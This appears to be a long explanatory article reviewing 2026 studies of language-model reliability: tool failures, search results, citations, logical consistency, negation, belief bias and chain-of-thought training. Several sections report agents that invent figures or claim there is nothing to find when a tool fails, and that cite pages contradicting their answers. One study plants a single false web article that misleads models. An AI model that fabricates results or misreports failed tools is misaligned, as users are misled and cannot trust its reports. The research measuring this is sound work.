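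Adding one instruction cut the overall rate from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. It required the model to begin with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and it listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Two other instructions told the model to check the result but didn't offer a "FAILED" option, and the rates with these were 4.5 and 6.5 percent. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an explicit alternative to answering. They found no instructions for handling a failed tool in the prompts of nine agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for connecting models to tools.

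However, every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. The 0.87 percent does not measure how often the extra line would make a model reject usable results. Another Google model assigned the labels, and the researchers compared its labels with a human annotator's on only 30 responses.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models longer tasks involving working files, databases and a local web server, and caused faults during the tasks. Of 2,100 runs with a fault, 17 percent ended in a fabrication. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 26 percent for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Fabrication was most common, at 38 percent of runs, when the fault was a plausible but incomplete result. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the model reported total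 revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In the same way, a model given an accident table with half its rows missing could report a believable but wrong death count.

Announced errors were more harmful here than in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark. When the system denied permission to read a file, the model reported the failure in 78 percent of runs but fabricated an answer in 15 percent. These tasks had several steps and sources, so a model could build an answer from other material. Kaynar and colleagues also added a second, stronger model to supervise the first, and a program that checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in any tool's output. This lowered the fabrication rate from 17 to 11 percent.

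An empty result can also mean that the model used the wrong search term. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined data services that companies already offer to other software. In 94 of 192 runs, the last result before the answer contained no rows. In 41 percent of these cases, the model wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find, and in 12 percent it invented a figure. One answer put the number of engineers at US companies at 5 to 7 million. Models tried another term in only 11 of the 94 cases, and none worked. They replaced "information security" with "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service accepted only "it".

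For GPT-6 Astra's safety document, OpenAI ran a simpler test on newer models. It gave them tasks that normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final answers that did not mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a later version of the test, Sol failed 77.8 percent of the time and Astra 1.6 percent. OpenAI left out the standard instructions that its products use to discourage this behaviour, so Sol probably did better in ordinary use. A model can also fail this test while answering correctly from memory, but the user would not know that it had not searched.

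### Results that do not contain the answer

When nothing in its collection answers a question, a search engine seldom returns an error. It returns the best matches it has. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this with 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each of 557 questions, they removed every passage that contained the answer and let the models search the rest.

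Three of the models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 64.5 percent of the questions wrongly on average and abstained on 24.4 percent. Across all the models in the main comparison, 65 percent of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then replaced the passages with a short message that the tool had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information. With this message, the same three models abstained on 83.7 percent of the questions and answered 10.5 percent wrongly.

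The message had little effect on two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They abstained on 1.4 percent of questions without it and 3.2 percent with it, because they answered from memory instead. After the message, they were right on 39 percent of the questions, while about 43 percent of their responses were wrong or hedged. Their memory was useful, but users expect a model that has just searched to base its answer on what it found. A general instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better, raising abstention to 17.3 percent.

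The message is also hard to produce outside an experiment. Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions had no answer in the collection, but a real search tool has to detect this itself. The simplest detector they tried identified 16 percent of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37 percent in the other.

### Answering from the snippets

The model may never open the right page, even when it is among the search results. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the tested models' training data ended. The facts include footballers' transfers, company revenues, deaths and new warnings on drug labels. Each has an old and a new value, so an outdated answer is easy to recognise.

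The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. It answered 93.5 percent of plain open questions correctly, not counting those on which it abstained. It ran a search for every prompt that allowed one, but in 53.6 percent of these cases it opened no page and relied on the search snippets.

In one prompt, Luna was told that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It answered yes, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

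In a controlled comparison, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six set-ups of open models the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the new value. Answers from snippets alone were outdated 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. The gap was widest in sport, where the open models' snippet-only answers were outdated 20.2 percent of the time, partly because the snippets contained the old club for about 70 percent of the sports facts, about as often as they contained the new one.

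This comparison alone does not prove that opening a page prevents errors. The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, also opened pages least often, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. Luna opened pages far more often in the controlled runs than with its own search, yet its accuracy on open questions was about the same, at 91.8 percent.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence by asking models to judge 50 outdated claims that named an athlete's former club. When Gemma 4 had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the claims, each time without opening a page. When the same page was already in the prompt, it accepted none. The open model gpt-oss-20b accepted 11 of 47 claims when it had to search and 1 of 50 when given the page, but Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 with the page supplied. Some tests on political claims also supply the evidence in advance,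 so their results exclude errors in finding and opening it.

### When the old answer overtakes the new one

Qwen3-8B made its remaining errors even though the right page was in the prompt. Walters and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's layers. A method called the logit lens applies the network's final scoring step to the numbers in earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of which answer is ahead at each layer.

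The researchers wrote pairs of prompts about athletes who had changed clubs. Both prompts listed facts about the player, including the old club as current, and asked which club the player was at. The second prompt also included the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page. For Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, adding the page raised Barcelona's score in a late layer of Qwen3-8B by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0, and the model answered "Barcelona". Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered "Newcastle".

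In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club typically took the lead in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, while in Gemma 4 the old club rose first and stayed ahead. Even in the failures, the page raised the new club's score, though by less than in the successes, and it did much less to lower the old club's score.

The prompts themselves named the old club, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of memory from the effect of a false statement in the question. It also describes what happened in the layers without showing what caused it, and it includes only 9 to 34 failures per model. In a separate test, models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the question after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures, perhaps because the question then came immediately before the answer.

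### One false page at the top

In a real dispute, web pages often contradict each other. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured the effect of a single false article. They used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some reliable and some not. They generated questions and removed any that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587. Each model tried every question ten times with ordinary search results, and ten times with a false article placed first in the results of its first search. The true articles remained available, the model could use its tools for up to 100 rounds, and the prompt advised it to be sceptical and compare sources.

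| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false top result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

One question asked for the maximum penalty under a fictional law on AI agents. Four separate articles correctly gave it as $2.5 million. A false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist and described the true figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 hardly searched more when faced with the conflict, averaging 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it.

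People who used the same search tool on 50 of the questions were right 98 percent of the time with ordinary results and 93 percent of the time with the false article. This shows that the questions were answerable, but the sample was small, and seeing each question in both conditions may have helped participants.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the experiment, dates from August 2025, so the drop may be a different size for the leading models of late 2026. In a fictional world, a model also lacks the background knowledge that might help it spot a false claim about a real law. However, a dispute over one town's accident figures is similar, because few models will have learned those figures in training.

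A page can mislead a model even if everything on it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions slightly so that the answers were different, then added accurate documents about the changed questions to the search collection. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. In the speed-limit dispute, correct accident figures for a neighbouring town could mislead a model in the same way.

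### Citations that contradict the answer

Walters and colleagues also checked the citations, calling one unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the value in the answer. With its own search, Luna gave an unfaithful citation in 2.6 percent of the answers they graded. In the controlled runs, the rate ranged from 1.0 percent for Luna to 9.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. The rate was 6.4 percent when the model had opened no page and 2.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened.

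Unfaithful citations were much more common when the answer was wrong. In controlled runs where the question asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers whose citations the researchers could check, but only 6 of 694 current ones. A reader who opened the cited page would have caught most of these outdated answers. This check would probably not have exposed the error in the PayPal answer, because the page it cited was also out of date.

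### How much search helps

Despite these failures, search greatly improved accuracy on the same set of facts. Walters and colleagues asked models to judge claims that contained either the old or the new value. Without search, the models were right 46 to 58 percent of the time, which is close to chance. In the controlled runs, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. Luna's accuracy rose from 56 to 97.5 percent when it used its own web search.

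These gains are larger than a user should expect on most questions, because the researchers chose facts that had changed after training, when a model's memory is least useful. Models also still differed widely when they could search. In the controlled runs, GLM-5.3-Flash judged 94 percent of the claims correctly and Gemma 4 judged 77 percent correctly, with the same search results available to both.

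## Whether the answer survives a logically equivalent rewording

A model may have complete and correct evidence and still give a verdict that depends on how the user phrased the question. A model that reasons logically must give consistent answers, and anyone can test for this by asking the same question twice in different words.

### Answers that have to fit together

A logical engine cannot accept both a claim and its negation. If it answers yes to "Is the pharmacy open on Sundays?", it cannot also answer yes to "Is the pharmacy closed on Sundays?" If it lacks the information, it can decline to answer either question without contradicting itself.

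When the answers are probabilities, the answers for a claim and its negation must sum to one: $P(A) + P(\neg A) = 1$. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 percent and, asked separately, puts the chance of a dry day at 40 percent. If he considers these fair prices, he will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he loses 10 cents either way.

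The statement "if A, then B" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A". "If Ana is on the train, does she have a ticket?" and "If Ana has no ticket, is she off the train?" need the same answer, because each implication is false only if Ana is on the train without a ticket. The rule does not cover statements with "probably" in them. For example, a French person is probably not a member of the French parliament, but a member of the French parliament is probably French.

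A logical engine also accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. If it answers yes to "Is every shop in the arcade closed on Mondays?", it has to answer yes to "Is the arcade's bakery closed on Mondays?" If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. But several claims can each be probable and still be unlikely to all be true. Ten independent claims that are each 90 percent likely have only about a 35 percent chance of all being true.

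Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, write such rules as logical formulas and calculate how well a model's word probabilities satisfy them. One formula requires that "dog" be an acceptable continuation of exactly one of "A golden retriever is a" and its negated version. They tested 12 models that had only been pre-trained, the largest with 14 billion parameters. On negation, the models did better than an uninformed guess in only 16 to 23 percent of examples. Larger models did worse on implication, where the share fell from 80 percent for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45 percent for the largest one tested. The larger models tended to favour the specific fact ("dog") over the broader one ("mammal"), although every dog is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues adjust for competition between words, but the result still concerns which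 words a model treats as acceptable, and they warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

Consistent answers can all be wrong. Someone who believes that 20 people died on a town's roads after a speed limit change, when the true number was eight, can give answers that match that figure however the question is worded. A judge who answers "unclear" to everything is also consistent. But if a model answers yes when asked whether a pharmacy is open at a certain time, and yes again when asked whether it is closed then, the user knows that at least one answer is false, even without knowing the opening hours.

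### One question in five wordings

In April 2026, researchers tested five models on 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". One base question is whether the ground is wet, given the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining and the fact that it is raining. The first rewording replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The second is "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" The third is whether the ground is not wet, which changes the right answer to "No", and the fourth is whether the ground "is made wet". Other families use De Morgan's laws, by which "not both" means the same as "at least one not", or reword statements containing "all", "some" or "none".

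The table gives the percentage of families in which a model got both the base question and the rewording right. The last column gives the percentage in which it got all five questions right.

| Model | Contrapositive | Double negation | Opposite question | Passive voice | De Morgan | "All", "some", "none" | All five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 60.3 |
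| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 83.1 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 96.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the base questions correctly. If it made independent errors at the same rate on every wording, it would get all five questions right in about 94.6 percent of families ($0.989^5$). It did so in only 60.3 percent, so the rewordings must cause most of the failures. Random sampling is an unlikely cause, because the researchers set the temperature to zero for every model except o4-mini, which does not allow that setting.

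Putting the question in the passive voice hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini, while using the contrapositive affected it most. The contrapositive takes an extra step because the model has to swap and negate the rule's two parts before applying it. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which tested 18 models on 493 sets of linked questions, describes the same contradiction, in which models affirm a conditional but deny its contrapositive.

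Writing out intermediate steps helps models answer consistently. The most consistent of the five models, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, and a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3 to 85.4 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 gained nothing overall because its gains and losses offset each other. Its share of fully correct families rose from 50 to 94 percent on nested negation but fell from 92 to 20 percent on questions about "all" and "some". A nested negation question may stack three negations in front of a simple claim such as "cats are mammals".

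Larger groups of claims are harder still. For example, three claims might be that a shop is open, that its lights are on if it is open, and that its lights are off. There are eight ways to label these claims true or false, but only four are logically consistent. In the hardest task in *LogiConBench* (Chen et al., 2026), models must list every consistent labelling of a set of claims. The best of 14 models got the whole list right only 34 percent of the time.

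### From "all" to "some"

GPT-5.4's drop on "all" and "some" may come from the answer key. In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "all unicorns are hairy" implies "some unicorns are hairy" because the things under discussion are assumed to exist. In modern logic, the premise is written $\forall x\,(Ux \to Hx)$, meaning that anything that is a unicorn is hairy. This is true even if there are no unicorns, but "some unicorns are hairy" requires at least one, so the inference fails.

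The two systems therefore disagree about which syllogisms are valid. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each built from "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". Traditional logic recognises 24 valid forms. Modern logic accepts 15 of them and rejects the other nine unless a further premise states that the things being described exist.

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this disagreement in *A Syllogistic Probe* to find out which logic a model follows. They wrote 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese, some about real things and some about things that do not exist. GPT-5 followed modern logic on every one, and o3 did so on almost all. The older GPT-4o mostly followed traditional logic, accepting about 93 percent of the English arguments. Reasoning moved models towards modern logic. For example, turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its agreement with modern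 logic from 70 to 98 percent on English syllogisms about real things.

If the answer key for the 350 families expects "some" to follow from "all", more reasoning would make GPT-5.4 depart from the key, and the test would count a defensible answer as an error. This would explain why its score fell on rewordings with "all", "some" and "none" but rose on nested negation. The explanation fits o4-mini less well, because that model also reasons before it answers, yet it matched the key on 90 percent of the rewordings with "all", "some" and "none". Settling the matter would require sorting the test items by whether they depend on this inference. Until then, the drop to 20 percent is weak evidence that reasoning harmed GPT-5.4's logic.

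The same ambiguity can affect a real dispute. "Everyone caught speeding on the new road was fined" is true in modern logic even if the police caught nobody. Most people would assume that somebody had been fined, so a model that follows the stricter convention of modern logic and does not draw that conclusion may surprise the person who asked.

### "Probably", "might" and "must"

Evidence in a dispute usually makes claims probable, and people express this in words more often than in numbers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short questions about what follows from statements worded this way. In one, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asked whether it is true that Savir might be there. The researchers varied the names, the event and the phrasing of the question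 while keeping the inference the same.

Many models favoured one answer, "yes" or "no", regardless of the logic. To expose this, Hasan and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for questions where the right answer is "yes" and those where it is "no", and used the lower figure as the model's score. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 50 percent. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50 percent. The best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.5 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57 percent. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever possible, so the scores are for quick answers.

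Mistakes in the answer key also lower some of these scores. Given "Savir might be at the party", the key marks "yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But "might" leaves open whether his coming is probable, so "yes" doesn't follow. Asking "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" avoids this problem. On questions about what was valid or invalid to conclude, Gemma 4 31B scored 100 percent to the nearest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84 percent, so the two Claude models still made real errors.

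Changing "incorrect" to "not correct" had an even larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5 percent of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", and 17.5 percent of the time when it began "Is it not correct that…?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that…?" Its share of "yes" answers rose from 24 to 85 percent. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that he came?" often invites agreement, like "He came, didn't he?" Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and the model may have interpreted the question as many people would. A user who wants a clear verdict would do better to avoid this phrasing.

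Another pair of wordings tests whether a model infers that two claims are probable together because each is probable separately. The inference is invalid, since two independent claims that are each 60 percent likely have only a 36 percent chance of both being true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it in 96 percent of cases when the question was about two people who would each probably come to a party, but in only 56 percent when it was about one person who would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation. The two versions have the same form, but someone who presents at an event normally has to attend it, so if the presentation is probable, both together are probable too. The model's "errors" on the second version could therefore reflect sensible background knowledge.

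Language models may do better when they answer in numbers rather than words. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, who asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities and found them internally coherent. The experiment used only one prompt format, so it did not test whether rewording the question would change the numbers.

### What is not the capital of Spain?

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", so almost any city except Madrid would be a suitable answer.

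The researchers counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly. The eight models repeated between 37 and 71 percent of their answers after the question was negated, for example answering "Madrid" to both the original question and its negation. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent. A person seeing such an odd question might suspect a typo and answer "Madrid" too, so these rates probably overstate how often models miss a "not" in a natural sentence.

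Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced the cause in four smaller open models. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. When the question contains a negation, some heads retrieve less information about the original answer, while others pass on the kind of answer required, such as a city. Certain neurons then raise the score of a favoured member of that category, such as Paris.

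To test whether this process changes the answer, the researchers measured the average difference a negation makes to the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, subtracting this difference in a middle layer restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.

Earlier psychological research suggests that people first call up the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. The models that Yoon and colleagues examined instead weaken the original answer and strengthen another. If the original answer, such as "Madrid", has strong enough support, the model still gives it, so a model can be most likely to overlook a "not" when it has learned the underlying fact best. The method also fails when the answer it strengthens is the one to be excluded, as would happen if a model whose usual alternative is "Paris" had to name a city that is not the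 capital of France.

### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

The models in most of these tests are no longer the strongest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from the autumn's leading families on tasks that people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four. Questions in a group require the same skill at the same difficulty, but they differ in names, layout or other details and may have different right answers. The exam therefore measures reliability across similar questions, which is broader than logical consistency.

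Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers picked from the six would all be right. If a model is right $c$ times out of six, this chance is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

With one error, the chance is 5/15, or 33 percent. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers in a family are right.

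The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent for whole families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent for whole families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4 percent on a single try and 73.7 percent for whole families.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70 percent of the time ($0.978^{16}$). Its actual score is much higher because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Asking one of those questions again would produce the same wrong answer and make that answer look more trustworthy. Asking a variant of the question would be a better check, because in the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions.

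Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than for easy questions in general. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which matters little in a text-only dispute. The nine best models got all 16 answers right 83 to 97 percent of the time on families without images. Only two of the 136 families test logical deduction.

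People were right 90.8 percent of the time on the base questions, but they answered each one only once, so their consistency is unknown. In a larger set of candidate questions, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did worse at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

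Besides rewording an argument, a test can keep its logical form and change its subject. Belief bias is the tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Its counterpart is the tendency to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All dogs are mammals. All mammals are animals. So all dogs are animals. | All dogs are mammals. All mammals can fly. So all dogs can fly. |
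| Invalid | All dogs are animals. Some animals are pets. So some dogs are pets. | All dogs are animals. Some animals are birds. So some dogs are birds. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so a logical engine gives them the same verdict. A judge with a strong belief bias accepts both arguments in the left column and rejects both in the right.

Psychologists were studying this effect in people by 1983. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that experiments in 2022 found similar effects in language models. It adds that later work located a circuit for syllogisms inside a model, and that other attention heads, which carry beliefs about the world, can interfere with this circuit. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also share other human errors. One is the conversion error, reading "all dogs are animals"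 as if it also meant that all animals are dogs. Another is the atmosphere effect, in which a conclusion seems to follow because it sounds like the premises, for example because both contain "some".

A 2026 contest at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, tested systems for belief bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains the scoring. The organisers sorted arguments into four groups like those in the table and measured how much each system's accuracy varied between them. They then divided accuracy by a number that grows with this variation, so a system that was usually right still lost marks if an argument's content influenced its answers.

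*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score. Its system used a language model to help reduce each argument to its logical form, then looked the form up in a table, so the argument's subject matter could not affect the verdict. The table held the 24 forms of traditional logic, which allows "some" to be inferred from "all". A model that rejects this inference could therefore lose marks here too, for a reason unrelated to belief bias.

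Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably remove bias from its answers. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the chain of thought often had the same bias as the direct answer. In one case, the model confused the obvious fact that birds are not cows with the question of whether the conclusion followed. The models were prompted to write out their steps within 512 tokens, and training a model to reason may have a stronger effect.

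In the experiment on "all" and "some", GPT-5 gave the same verdict on every syllogism of a given form, in both languages and whether or not the things existed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview agreed with modern logic on 99 percent of English syllogisms about real things but only 64 percent of those about things that do not exist, where it mostly accepted the inference to "some". One might expect the reverse, because that inference is safer when the things are known to exist. Zang and colleagues varied whether the subject exists, not whether the conclusion is believable, so even GPT-5's perfect consistency is only indirect evidence that the newest models have overcome belief bias.

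Two other results from 2026 suggest that models' expectations still affect their answers. *DERELAB* tested how models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against what they expected. It found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, though Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode suppressed the bias. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given.

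Users can also check a model's judgement of a live dispute by changing the subject of the argument. The resident inferred from the lower death count that the speed limit had caused it. An argument of the same form is that if the cat ate the fish, the plate will be empty; the plate is empty; so the cat ate the fish. If a model accepts the resident's argument but points out that a dog could have emptied the plate, its position on speed limits has affected its judgement of the logic.

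## What step-by-step reasoning adds, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In most of the rewording tests, models gave more consistent answers when they wrote out their reasoning first. A common objection is that this written reasoning can only be imitation, because a language model just predicts the next token.

### "It only predicts the next token"

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise describes the objective of pre-training, while the conclusion is about the computation the network learned to meet that objective. Training rewards good predictions without prescribing how the network makes them. For example, a text might contain "4,817 + 2,956 =". There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of their sums appear nowhere in the training text. A network that continued all of them correctly would need to have learned something that works like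 addition. Experiments can test whether a particular model has learned it.

Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a two-step inference inside a single pass through the network. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, although Texas appeared nowhere in the text, and these features helped to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers also found a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so inference and simple association both contributed.

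Some sceptics remain unconvinced. The linguist Emily Bender classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines" (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The better sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on what these systems are called, is that a model could make correct inferences about Texas and still have no general procedure, only many local methods that work on material like its training text and fail elsewhere.

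The best-known evidence for this is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle barely helped.

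Lawsen replied that much of the collapse came from the way the models were tested. A tower of $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, more than the models had room to write out. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models lost marks for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models did well. The reply does not refute Apple's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a tower that took 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing that took 11. Hanoi solutions are common on the web, so familiarity is a plausible explanation. The models tested date from early 2025, and their scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

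### What written steps add to a single pass

Today's language models use a network design called the transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, a model that doesn't write out its steps has to fit the whole calculation into those layers. Writing out the steps lets each pass through the network start from the result of the previous pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that the network's depth bounds the number of serial steps when none are written, and that writing $T$ steps raises the bound to $T$.

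Suppose a model must decide, from a list of several hundred roads between pairs of towns, whether someone can drive from the first town to the last. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that a transformer of limited depth cannot in general answer such questions directly, if a standard but unproven assumption about computational complexity holds. With written steps, the model can list the towns one road away, then those two roads away, and so on.

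*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, reports that nearly all known results place transformers that don't write out intermediate steps in a class called TC⁰. This is roughly the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. With no limit on the number of written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can.

The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length (about 20 steps for a million tokens) adds little, while a number that grows in proportion to the input adds much more. The paper cautions that these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, and do not show that training will find them.

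Few everyday disputes need hundreds of serial steps. The residents' argument about the speed limit takes three or four, so the limit on serial steps probably doesn't explain a model's mistakes about it. That limit matters more when a model has to reconstruct a timeline from dozens of statements or recalculate a disputed budget.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of the steps. For each problem, the training program has the model write several chains of thought, each ending in an answer. A checker compares every answer with the answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. In group relative policy optimisation, the method DeepSeek used for R1, attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then works out how much better the attempt did than the rest of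 its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those in attempts with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

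The reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain with a false step that happens to end at the right answer gets the same reward as a flawless one. The method also needs an answer key, which exists for algebra and programming but not for whether the limit cut road deaths or whether it is right to lie for a friend. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's view that this is why models have improved so much at code and mathematics while some chatbots still get simple everyday questions wrong.

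### Fifty physics calculations

On problems with checkable answers, the best models now match leading experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, with numerical answers that are hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. One requires finding a published set of equations for a five-dimensional spacetime, adapting them to four dimensions and solving them numerically. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the open model GLM 5.3 got 21.

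The researchers at first counted several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, subtle errors turned up in the physicists' own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answer was right in every case. A verdict that contradicts the accepted answer can be evidence against that answer, at least where somebody can redo the calculation. But these errors came to light through disagreement, so a mistake that both Astra and a physicist made could still be in the answer key.

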